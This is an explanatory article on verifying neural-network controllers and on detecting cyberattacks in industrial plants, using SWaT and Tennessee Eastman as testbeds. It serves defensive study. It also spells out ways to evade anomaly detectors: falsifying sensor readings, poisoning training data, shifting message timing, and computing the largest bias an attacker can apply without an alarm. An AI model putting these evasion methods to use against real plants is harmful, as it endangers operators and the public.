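Most proofs took seconds, but times varied widely on the hard plants. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and needed 58 minutes. Disproving a property requires only one run that violates it. CORA searches for one by ordinary simulation, then encloses that run in rigorous bounds because the simulation is not exact.

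The competition calls the second double-pendulum controller "more robust", but all three tools found that it breaks its limits. Those limits are tighter than the first controller's, so the results do not show which controller is better.

The fourth tool, immrax from the Georgia Institute of Technology, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of holding each output until the next step. This changed the result for the single pendulum. The controller meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds, but when it acts continuously, the pendulum reaches the safe angle too late from one corner of the starting set. A proof therefore holds only for the timing it assumes, and a plant owner who moves the same network to a faster computer may need a new proof. For the rotating body, the text on immrax reports a proof, but its results table reports a refutation.

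The pole-balancing cart is hard to verify mainly because its controller acts 50 times a second, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

The docking benchmark has remained unsolved for years. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit, which falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The starting set may also contribute, because at its nearest corner the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. A speed estimate 2 per cent too high would therefore exceed the limit. JuliaReach found a proof when the starting velocities were half as large.

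How a controller is trained can make its safety much easier to prove. The robot's second controller learned from sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the ordinary controller.

The 12 plants are vehicles, aircraft and mechanical systems, and none comes from the process industry. They have at most 12 state variables, and their networks have at most a thousand neurons. A detailed model of a distillation column may have many more state variables, because it may track the temperature and composition on dozens of trays. Process plants are slower, so there are fewer control steps to verify per hour. A controller that acts once a minute takes only 60 steps an hour, but that is still 1,440 steps a day, and the longest benchmark has 500.

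### Proofs without a time limit

The column at Yokkaichi runs for months between shutdowns, so a proof that covers 40 seconds is of little use there. For a proof that never expires, engineers look for a quantity that every step reduces. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step than before it. For the tank, V = x² works:

V(next) = (0.5x)² = 0.25·V(x)

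Each step removes three quarters of V. If the level starts within 1 metre of the set point, V starts at no more than 1 and never rises above 1. This single-step calculation therefore proves, without computing the endless series of sets, that the level stays within 1 metre forever and converges to the set point.

A barrier function proves only that the plant stays in its safe set. It is a function h that is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and engineers have to show that the loop cannot push it below zero. For the tank, take h = 1 − x². After one step from any safe level, h is 1 − 0.25x², which is at least 0.75, so the level stays safe. A controller that always set u to zero would also pass, because a safe level would simply stay where it was. In continuous time, Li and colleagues use the condition

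dh/dt ≥ −k·h, with k above zero

The state may move quickly towards the boundary when it is far away and h is large, but it may not cross the boundary, where h is zero.

Plants with two or more variables need an extra condition. Let V = x² + y², and suppose a verifier has proved that V falls at every step that starts in the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9), V is 1.62. The next state could be (1.2, 0.1), where V is only 1.45 but the state is outside the square, so the proof does not cover the following step. The guarantee therefore holds only in a region V < ρ that fits inside the square. The largest such region here is the circle of radius 1, which covers 79 per cent of the square.

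α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, so Li and colleagues rewrite the requirement as a condition on every state x in a box B:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and the next state is in B

Here κ is the fraction by which V must decrease at each step, which is 0.75 for the tank. States outside the region satisfy the first part of the condition, so only states inside it must satisfy the second.

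A suitable V is hard to guess for most realistic plants, so researchers train a second network to represent it, often together with the controller. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier has to check the rest. It bounds V(next) − V(x) as a single formula containing the controller and the plant once and the V network twice. If the check succeeds, V is valid regardless of how it was found. If the verifier finds a state where V rises, the researchers add that state to the training data and continue training.

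The check runs into trouble close to the target. In the tank, take a cell of levels between a and b. Interval arithmetic gives

V(next) − V(x) ≤ 0.25·b² − a²

This is below zero only if b is less than 2a. Seven cells can cover the levels from 1 centimetre to 1 metre above the set point, and seven more can cover the same range below it. But a cell that starts at zero never passes, however small it is. Better bounds can't fully solve this, because the drop in V shrinks to zero at the set point. At 1 millimetre from the set point, the drop is 0.00000075, which is less than the tolerance of 0.000001 in one of the tutorial's examples.

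Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, leave a small region around the target out of the check for this reason. They trained controllers for an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system, divided the state space into cells, and used a mixed-integer solver to compute an upper bound on V(next) − V(x) in each cell. If every bound is negative, V falls throughout the checked area. Under some further conditions, this shows that the state comes close to the target and stays there. It doesn't show that the state converges exactly, but few plants need it to.

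One of their designs for V also guarantees, by its construction, that

(μ²/2)·d² ≤ V ≤ (ν²/2)·d²

where d is the distance from the target and μ and ν are constants that the designer chooses. The verifier then no longer has to check that V is positive. The constants also restrict the shape of the region that the proof can cover. The edge of the region V < ρ lies between √(2ρ)/ν and √(2ρ)/μ from the target. With ν = 4μ, the region can reach at most four times as far in one direction as in another. If the states that really lead to the target form a longer and thinner region, the proof will miss part of it.

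### When the model is wrong

The proof for the tank assumes that each unit of inflow raises the level by exactly 0.5 metres. If the true figure is b, the next level is (1 − b)·x, and V still falls as long as b is between 0 and 2. The proof could therefore cover a valve three times as strong as assumed, but not one five times as strong, like the one on the narrower tank. Engineers can include such a range in a proof, but they must justify it with measurements and recheck it whenever the plant changes. The engineers at Yokkaichi modified the plant during a shutdown, so they would have had to repeat this work.

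The same proof assumes a perfect level sensor. If the reading is wrong by e, the next level is 0.5x − 0.5e, and V can rise when the level is already close to the set point. But a weaker statement still holds:

V(next) ≤ 0.5·V(x) + 0.5·e²

With errors of up to 0.1 metres, the last term is at most 0.005. Once V is at or below 0.01, it stays there, so the level remains within 0.1 metres of the set point. Li and colleagues give a general theorem of this kind, which α,β-CROWN can check. The proof holds only while e stays within its limit. If the sensor sticks at 0.2 metres, the network keeps draining the tank by 0.1 metres a minute until it is empty. The proof also fails if an attacker can falsify readings by more than the limit without setting off an alarm.

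### Rounding and imprecise actuators

The equations so far use exact real numbers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend proofs of safety over unlimited time to cover errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They start with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are safe in each state. They prove the rule safe, then use a neural network verifier to show that the controller always obeys it.

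The simplest example is a robot that drives towards a wall. At distance p, it chooses a speed v for the next T seconds, and the rule allows any v ≥ 0 for which p − T·v ≥ 0. With exact numbers, the robot never hits the wall. But once it reaches the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and the slightest error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not solve the problem, because small errors can still carry the robot forward a little at a time. The rule becomes robust if the robot may also reverse.

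Teuber and colleagues found the same flaw in a rule for adaptive cruise control that already had a published safety proof. The rule let a car follow so closely that only full braking, at exactly the planned force, would prevent a crash. They revised the rule and verified a network with 256 ReLUs, allowing its acceleration command to be wrong by up to 1.0 in the model's units. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when they allowed no error.

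A second tool then generated fixed-point code for the network and guaranteed that its rounding error stays within the same limit. This addresses the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues demonstrated, because the proof now covers the deployed program's arithmetic. However, the researchers let rounding error use up the whole allowance of 1.0, so strictly the guarantee leaves no room for brakes that respond imprecisely. An engineer would have to divide the allowance between rounding error and braking error.

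A control envelope can also serve as a run-time safeguard if a monitor checks every command against it and replaces any that violate it.

### The worst sensor error at every moment

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies controllers that rely on uncertain measurements. For each starting state, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes the plant's smallest margin to failure over a given period, assuming every error is as harmful as possible. A state is safe if this margin is positive. The calculation starts at the end of the period, when the smallest margin is the current one, and works backwards in time over a grid of states.

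One test case was an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. It has to stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The controller was safe when the error limits covered 99.68 per cent of the errors on test images, but not when they covered 99.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues made it safe at 99.7 per cent too by changing two of its settings.

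The guarantee does not cover the remaining images. If a new image arrived every second and the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one error beyond the 99.68 per cent limit. Many of those runs would probably still stay safe, since the analysis assumes the worst error at every moment. However, the test images came from a flight simulator, and errors may be larger on images from a real camera.

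In a second case, a rover had to avoid obstacles while its position error grew with time. For the version with model predictive control (MPC), the researchers ran 10,000 random simulations from each state on the grid, and the simulations missed many unsafe states that the analysis found. For neural-network controllers, they first used α,β-CROWN to bound the possible commands in each state. In a simplified test, NNV, an established set-based tool, marked as unsafe a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method did. NNV needed about 15 minutes on a 24-core processor, and the new method needed about 27 seconds on a graphics card.

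The grid limits this method to systems with few variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables require a million points, and the 12 variables of the ARCH-COMP quadrotor would require 10²⁴. The values on the grid are also numerical approximations.

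## Intrusion detection from process data: the SWaT water-treatment testbed

The proofs for control loops hold only while sensor errors stay within a stated limit, so a plant needs another way to detect readings that an attacker has falsified beyond that limit. Many detectors learn what normal operation looks like, and researchers often test them on recordings from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed in Singapore. Published scores on SWaT reach 0.99 out of 1, but a detector that outputs random numbers gets 0.96 under one common scoring rule.

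### The plant and its recordings

SWaT, a small working treatment plant for security research, can produce five US gallons (about 19 litres) of treated water a minute. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: raw-water intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination, reverse osmosis, and distribution, along with the backwash that cleans the ultrafiltration membranes. One network links the PLCs to their sensors and actuators, and a second links the PLCs to each other.

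The public SWaT dataset records 51 sensors and actuators once per second. It covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which engineers attacked the plant, for example by making a tank overflow. They designed the attacks by hand, which was slow because some attempts had no effect on the process. Umer and colleagues count 36 attacks, while an article in Communications of the ACM lists 41.

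Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, count 54,621 seconds of attack, or about 15 hours. The 36 attacks last 25 minutes on average. They fill about 12 per cent of the records from the attack days, far more than they would in a real plant.

### Learning what normal looks like

Most of these detectors train only on normal data. Some predict the next readings from earlier ones, often with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward through a sequence. Others compress the current readings and try to reconstruct them. Both kinds raise an alarm when the residual, the difference between the model's output and the actual readings, is too large.

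Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to reconstruct readings. Take two flow meters on the same pipe that normally agree. On a chart with one meter on each axis, normal readings lie along a diagonal line, and PCA finds that line. Now an attacker changes the second meter from 2 to 1 cubic metre an hour while the first stays at 2. Both values are common in normal operation, so a check on each meter's range finds nothing wrong. But the nearest point on the line is (1.5, 1.5), so both readings are off by 0.5. The mean squared error is

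E = ½·[(2 − 1.5)² + (1 − 1.5)²] = 0.25

If E almost never exceeds 0.01 in normal operation, this is a clear alarm. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, can learn curved relationships as well as straight ones.

The threshold also comes from normal data. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector whose threshold lies above 99.5 per cent of the errors in training. At one decision per second, the other 0.5 per cent amounts to 432 flagged seconds on a normal day. The detector reduces this number by averaging the error over a short period before it decides. Other designs add up errors over time, so that small but persistent ones also trigger an alarm.

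Rare normal events are particularly likely to cause false alarms. One pump in SWaT's last stage ran for only 3,164 of 410,400 seconds of normal operation, or 0.77 per cent. The 0.5 per cent of training records above the threshold could all come from the time that pump was running, and would then cover almost two thirds of that time. Operators would get false alarms almost every time the pump started.

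### Precision, recall and alarms per day

Take one day of 86,400 one-second records with two attacks, one of 50 minutes and one of 10. A detector flags 1,800 of the 3,600 attack seconds, including some in each attack. It also flags 828 normal seconds, which is 1 per cent of them. Precision is the share of flagged records that really belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack records that the detector flags:

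precision = 1,800 / (1,800 + 828) = 0.68

recall = 1,800 / 3,600 = 0.50

The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.58.

None of these figures gives the number of separate false alarms. The 828 seconds falsely flagged as attacks could produce 828 alarms for operators that day if they are scattered, but only 14 if they come in unbroken runs of a minute.

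Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate of attacks. In a plant with one hour of attacks a year, the same detector's precision would fall below 0.6 per cent.

A detector with a high F1 score can still raise many false alarms. *ASTRO* (2026) tests a detector built on a neural network that models links between sensors. The detector scored an F1 of 0.99 on SWaT, but it flagged about 20,000 of 496,800 records without attacks, which is 4 per cent, or almost an hour a day. If the test data had SWaT's usual share of attacks, an F1 of 0.99 would allow false positives in at most 0.3 per cent of normal records.

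### Full credit for one hit

Many studies apply a rule called point adjustment before they calculate F1. If a detector flags even one record during an attack, the rule counts every record of that attack as detected.

A second detector might flag 1 per cent of all seconds at random. On the day with two attacks, it would flag about 36 attack seconds and 828 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.016. It would almost certainly hit each attack at least once, so after point adjustment it would have 3,600 correct detections and 828 false ones, for an F1 of 0.90. The first detector has the same number of false positives and also hit both attacks, so its adjusted F1 is also 0.90, even though the two detectors' scores differed before adjustment.

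*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends point adjustment on the grounds that operators need to know whether a detector noticed an event, not how often its score crossed the threshold. One alarm may be enough for that purpose, but point adjustment also raises precision, because a single lucky hit in a 50-minute attack adds 3,000 correct detections while each false positive still counts as one.

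*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of metrics, recommends a composite score for such cases that combines the share of attacks detected with the ordinary precision for individual records. On this score, the first detector gets 0.81 and the random one gets 0.08.

Point adjustment also does not penalize late detection. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), an attack lasts seven time steps. A detector that flags the first three gets the same adjusted recall as one that flags only the fourth, fifth and sixth, although a tank may already have overflowed by the fourth step. One variant of the rule gives credit only for alarms raised within a set time after the attack begins.

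Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the proposed replacement metrics on six other benchmarks. In a single run, random scores rarely came close to the best real detector's under any of these metrics. But when Lyu ran the random detector three times and kept only its best score, that score reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's on more than a quarter of the data series under the affiliation-F1 metric. Metrics based on precision and recall were much harder to inflate this way.

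### Simple detectors against deep ones

*Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared published detectors with very simple ones on SWaT. One of its measures scores whole intervals and penalises a detector for raising many separate alarms for one attack.

| Method | F1 with point adjustment | Ordinary F1 | Interval F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep) | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
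| GDN (deep) | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| TranAD (deep) | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| Overall size of the readings | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.366 |
| Check of each sensor's normal range | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.230 |

Random scores beat every other method under point adjustment, but their ordinary F1 was 0.218, about what a detector would get by flagging every record. PCA had the best ordinary F1, and scoring each record by the overall size of its readings, without any model of the plant, did better than one of the deep networks.

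The researchers then trained linear models to copy the deep ones. The copy of GDN scored 0.808 and the copy of TranAD 0.800, almost the same as the originals. Any more complicated relationships the deep models learned did not help them find the attacks in SWaT.

These results do not prove that PCA is always better. Sarfraz and colleagues followed the published studies in choosing each method's threshold using the test labels, which a plant operator does not have. With thresholds from separate validation data, Ozbek and colleagues obtained 0.813 for PCA and 0.881 for an LSTM autoencoder. They judged the autoencoder on 30-second windows but PCA on single records. They also split most of the data at random, so PCA's training and test sets contained neighbouring seconds. The gap is small enough that these choices could explain it.

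Developers continue to publish high scores. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) presents a small network for PLC-class hardware, with an F1 of about 0.98 from only ten of the 51 readings. Because scoring rules differ between papers, a plant engineer can learn little from comparing such figures. Running PCA on the same data with the same rules is more useful, since it shows whether the new detector does better than PCA. Sarfraz and colleagues would stop using SWaT as a benchmark altogether, because they consider it flawed and unreliable.

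### A second plant and unfamiliar attacks

Argonne National Laboratory has tested detectors on data from its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), which circulates liquid sodium to test components for sodium-cooled nuclear reactors but has no nuclear core. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) altered recorded METL data to imitate 12 kinds of attack and compared four detectors in 243 experiments.

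They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a record under attack gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. A random detector gets 0.5. A statistical method that looks for sudden changes averaged 0.785, an LSTM 0.636 and an autoencoder 0.580. But AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would set off more alarms than the control room could handle.

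In the 2026 comparison, Blakely therefore fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1 per cent, or about three false alarms a day. The comparison covered 11 detectors on METL and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Each detector was trained on normal data from the plant it would be tested on, and Blakely applied the same seven kinds of disturbance to both plants.

In the simulation, the best of the classical detectors, which include PCA, flagged every altered record for six of the seven disturbances. At METL it did so for five, and its detection rate for an artificial oscillation in the flow fell from 100 to 6 per cent. The neural detectors' performance dropped much more at METL. For slow sensor drift, for example, the best of them flagged every altered record in the simulation but only 10 per cent at METL. When the disturbance replaced live readings with earlier ones,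 no detector flagged anything in the simulation or at METL.

A detector that flags 10 per cent of the records may still detect the attack, so these figures do not mean that 90 per cent of attacks succeeded. In other ways the test was easy, because the period that Blakely altered lay within the detectors' training period and METL was running steadily almost throughout. The results therefore do not show how a detector would perform a month later or during a start-up.

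The ranking of the detectors carried over between the two plants better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1 per cent limit, about 22 per cent of detector pairs changed order. A benchmark can therefore help an engineer choose which detectors to try, but the engineer still has to measure how well they work on the plant's own data.

Detectors trained on both attacks and normal data show a similar drop in performance on unfamiliar attacks. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) reports tests in which researchers left one type of attack out of the training data and then tried to detect it. Detection rates, published as above 99 per cent, fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 per cent for some of the omitted types. Detectors trained only on normal data avoid this dependence on known attacks, although using known attacks to choose their settings can reintroduce some of it.

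### What the labels leave out

SWaT's labels record only whether the plant was under attack at a given second. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, argue that operators need to know more. A valve that slams shut may require an immediate safety trip, whereas a drifting sensor may only need recalibration over the next few hours.

The study divided the recordings from SWaT and two other testbeds into windows of 60 records and measured five kinds of behavior: drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition and the switching of actuators. The other testbeds were WADI, a water-distribution system in Singapore, and HAI, which combines industrial equipment with simulation.

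Attacks looked very different across datasets. In HAI, the typical largest jump between two consecutive records was 24 per cent higher during attacks than in normal operation, while in SWaT it was 85 per cent lower, partly because many attacks froze the readings. A detector that looks for sudden changes could therefore do well on HAI but score SWaT's attacks as unusually quiet periods, much as Blakely's change detector did with stuck sensors.

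The researchers then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell attacks from normal operation in SWaT. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 85.4 per cent. This fell to 37.8 per cent when the model also had to identify the main behavior in each attack window. The same added task lowered the score from 85.2 to 42.9 per cent in WADI and from 76.7 to 58.0 per cent in HAI.

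Part of this drop is unavoidable because choosing among several classes is harder than choosing between two. The behavior labels also came from the researchers' own formulas, and many windows contain more than one behavior. As Kampourakis and colleagues point out, the lower score does not prove that the simple classifier was missing attacks. The result shows that a detector with a good overall score may still give operators little help in deciding what to do.

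### When attackers alter the readings

An attacker who can falsify the data a detector receives may be able to hide an ongoing attack. Two 2019 studies measured this on the detectors of the time.

Erba and colleagues tested an autoencoder on data from BATADAL, a simulated water network, and on recordings from WADI. When the attacker concealed nothing, the autoencoder flagged 60 per cent of the attack records in BATADAL and 68 per cent in WADI. When the attacker altered readings to resemble normal operation, recall fell to 14 per cent in BATADAL and to between 7 and 31 per cent in WADI. Even when the attacker could alter only the readings from one PLC, recall fell as low as 34 per cent in BATADAL and 12 per cent in WADI.

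In a repeat of the test on the live WADI plant, the detector flagged four of the five harmful manipulations when the readings were genuine and none when they were falsified.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM detector on SWaT. When the detector monitored 12 sensors, an attacker had to control an average of 2.87 of them to hide an attack. When it monitored 26 sensors and actuators, the average rose to 3.74. The share the attacker needed fell from 24 to 14 per cent, so adding signals did not give proportionally more protection.

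Zizzo and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and an accurate model of the plant, which few intruders would have. Erba and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't know how the detector worked, and detection still fell sharply. If normal operation is regular enough to imitate, an attacker can evade the detector without fully understanding it.

How the data reach the detector makes a big difference. In both studies, the attacker could change the readings sent to the detector without changing those that the PLC used. Zizzo and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same false data had to deceive the detector and make the PLC damage the process. Those researchers found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector. Plants can use this by giving the detector the same data as the PLC, or by adding a few sensors with a separate connection.

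Adversarial training, which improved CERN's collimator network, is difficult to apply here because these detectors have no examples of attacks to learn from.

### Attacks in the training data

An attack can also weaken a detector before anyone switches it on. Engineers usually train detectors on old plant records, and if those records contain an unnoticed attack, the detector learns to treat it as normal. Mistakes in labeling or combining files can have the same effect.

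Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 detectors on SWaT with three kinds of contamination in the normal training data: randomly chosen attack records, attack records that looked most like normal ones, and random noise added to some of the normal records. They contaminated between 1 and 10 per cent of the training data and kept the validation and test data clean. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

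| Detector | What it measures | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a 30-second sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a record is compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles between a record and its neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
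| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How rare each reading is by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from large groups of normal records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
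| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

When random attack records made up 1 per cent of the training data, the angle-based detector's score fell from 0.874 to 0.305 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. In a week of training data, 1 per cent is only about an hour and 40 minutes. Random noise had little effect, but the experiment covered only one noise strength.

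The detectors that compare a record with its neighbours probably suffered most because a few attack records in the training data are enough to make a similar attack look normal. PCA summarises the whole dataset in a few directions, and 1 per cent of the records barely shifts them. For the detectors that judge single records, the test design may also have made the damage worse, because Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random and seconds from the same attack could appear in both the contaminated training data and the test. An unrelated attack in the training data might do less harm.

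PCA may be less stable when an attacker designs the contamination. The contamination in this study was not optimised against any detector, and Ozbek and colleagues cite research from 2009 in which deliberately constructed data distorted PCA. Even with clean training data, PCA missed 31 per cent of SWaT's attack records, compared with 14 per cent for the local outlier factor. Operators who cannot confirm that their old records are free of attacks may still prefer PCA. Others can check the records before training and keep a protected copy, so that an intruder cannot add an attack to them later.

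### Blind spots in network traffic

Network detectors also have weaknesses. They usually group messages into short time windows and calculate statistics such as the number of messages in each. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) found in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* that small changes in timing can alter these statistics enough to hide malicious traffic, without changing the messages themselves.

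The effect depended heavily on the type of traffic. Against one neural network, the success rate was close to zero for several attack types in one dataset but 96 per cent for a slow denial-of-service attack in another. Part of that 96 per cent came from windows that no longer contained attack messages, so the detector had nothing to classify. Ennaji and colleagues also tested defences, including a monitor that looked for drifting message times. It missed 92 per cent of the attack traffic with the smallest timing changes, but only 34 per cent of the traffic with the largest.

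The traffic came from general industrial datasets, not from SWaT. Changing message timing in a plant like SWaT would not hide a rising tank level from a process-data detector that receives accurate sensor readings.

### Explaining an alarm

If a detector reports only that something is abnormal among 51 signals, the operator still has to find out where. Researchers at the University of Bristol added explanations to two SWaT detectors, ECOD and DeepSVDD, as Communications of the ACM reports. ECOD scores how extreme each reading is compared with normal data. DeepSVDD is a neural network that maps normal records close to a central point and measures how far a new record lies from it. Together they flagged 40 of the 41 attacks. ECOD caught more attacks than DeepSVDD but also gave more false alarms, and a plant that uses both has to handle false alarms from each.

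For every alarm, another program estimates how much each sensor and actuator contributed to the anomaly score. One of the methods, SHAP, compares the score with and without each reading, across many combinations of the other readings, and averages the differences.

*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) pairs an anomaly detector with a language model that diagnoses anomalies from the detector's output and the state of the equipment. The detector flagged 83 per cent of SWaT's anomalous samples, so some attacks never reach the language model for diagnosis.

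The sensor with the largest contribution may not be the one an attacker changed. In the example with two flow meters, PCA assigns an error of 0.5 to each, so the operator cannot tell from the explanation which meter is wrong. More physical information can show which one it is. If the pipe fills a closed tank and the level shows two cubic metres arriving every hour, the meter that reads 1 must be wrong. PRO-AID, a diagnostic program that Blakely, Li and colleagues tested at METL, works this way. It uses conservation of mass and energy to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, compares them with related readings, and calculates which faults best explain the differences.

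## Detecting attacks when a learned controller runs the process: the Tennessee Eastman plant

The detectors tested on SWaT used recordings of a plant run by fixed PLC programs. Such recordings can't show what would have happened if the controller had acted differently, so researchers need a simulation to study how a learned controller responds to false readings. Many use the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a chemical plant that engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company published in 1993.

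### The plant

Four gases react to form two liquid products, called G and H, and a by-product. The mixture passes from the reactor through a condenser into a separator, which splits liquid from gas. A compressor returns unused gas to the reactor, and a stripper purifies the liquid. The controller receives 41 measurements and can adjust 12 variables, mostly valve positions. According to *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), the plant is open-loop unstable, meaning small deviations grow unless corrected. The simulation shuts down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa (about 30 times atmospheric pressure) or 175 °C, or if a vessel becomes too full or too empty.

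Engineers can run the plant to make equal masses of G and H, or nine times as much G as H. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that flows, pressures and temperatures differ between these modes. A detector trained on only one mode may therefore flag a change of product as an attack.

### False readings in a simplified plant

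Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues wrote *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011) soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed PLCs and hid the changes from engineers. They argued that intruders may hide how they got in, but to do damage they must eventually make the process depart from what a model of the plant predicts.

They tested this on a simplified version of the plant with a single reaction and four PI control loops (PID without the derivative term). The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa. The purge valve releases gas when the pressure is too high, which wastes reactants, so running close to the 3,000 kPa limit is cheaper.

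When the attacker made the pressure sensor report its lowest possible value, the controller closed the purge valve to raise the pressure. The true pressure passed 3,000 kPa after almost 19 hours. Falsifying the sensor for the production rate or the one for the composition of the purged gas never pushed the pressure that high.

The researchers also blocked readings instead of falsifying them, so the controller kept using the last value it had received. In 20 runs with 20-hour attacks, the pressure stayed below 2,900 kPa, and they concluded that such attacks hardly matter for this plant. That conclusion may not hold for well-timed attacks. *Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) cites later research by Krotofil and colleagues in which blocking readings at the right moment could make the process unsafe. A reading frozen near the set point does little harm, but if it freezes while the pressure is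 unusually low, the controller keeps raising the pressure.

### A residual test with memory

A detector that looks at each residual separately has to choose between many false alarms and missing small errors that last. Cárdenas and colleagues used a cumulative test, which adds up the residuals over time:

S = max(0, previous S + |residual| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The constant b is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so S usually stays near zero.

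In a tank with b = 0.5 cm and a threshold of 5 cm, a lasting residual of 0.5 cm never raises an alarm, because S stays at zero. With a lasting residual of 2 cm, S grows by 1.5 cm at each step and raises the alarm at the fourth, when it reaches 6 cm. A single spike of 5.5 cm brings S to exactly 5 cm, which does not raise the alarm. If the residual then returns to zero, S takes ten steps to fall back to zero, and a second spike of the same size during that time would trigger the alarm.

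These figures assume that the plant model runs independently of the falsified sensor. The model used by Cárdenas and colleagues predicts the pressure from the commands sent to the valves. Many industrial models also use each new reading to correct their predictions, so an attacker could make the prediction follow the false value and keep the residual small. But without any correction, a model's predictions will drift from the plant's actual behavior, especially if the plant is open-loop unstable like the full Tennessee Eastman process. Engineers can correct the model with other sensors, preferably ones on a separate connection.

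For the pressure sensor, Cárdenas and colleagues chose b = 4.1 kPa and a threshold of 10,000 kPa. The threshold is high because S adds up many readings. The detection times in the paper imply one reading every six minutes. If an attacker halves the reported pressure, the residual is about 1,350 kPa and S passes the threshold at the eighth reading, 42 minutes after the first. A reading that is 10 per cent too low takes just under four hours to detect.

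The test gave no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs of 40 hours each, a total of more than four and a half years. But the linear plant model is accurate only near the usual operating conditions. A real plant that changes products or starts up after maintenance would probably produce larger residuals.

### What an undetected attacker could do

The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows the plant model, the values of b, the thresholds, and the controller's commands. The attacker wants to raise the pressure and stay undetected for 20 hours.

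In a bias attack, the attacker shifts every reading by the same amount c. To remain undetected for n readings, the shift can be at most

c = threshold/n + b

Over 200 readings this gives 10,000/200 + 4.1, or about 54 kPa. The controller would then raise the true pressure to about 2,754 kPa on average. The highest pressure in the runs without attacks was 2,757 kPa, so this attack has little effect. A constant shift of 300 kPa could last the full 20 hours only if the threshold were about six times as high.

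A surge attack begins with the largest possible false reading, then keeps S at the threshold. The reactor responds so slowly that the large errors are over before the pressure has changed much. The most successful attack, called geometric, begins with tiny changes and makes the largest ones at the end. At the chosen thresholds, undetected attacks did not push the pressure past the limit, even when the attacker controlled all three sensors.

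This is encouraging, but the researchers simulated only three attack patterns, and others might do more harm. They also credit part of the result to the control system. None of its loops reads every sensor or controls every valve, which limits how far one false reading can spread.

### When the controller is learned

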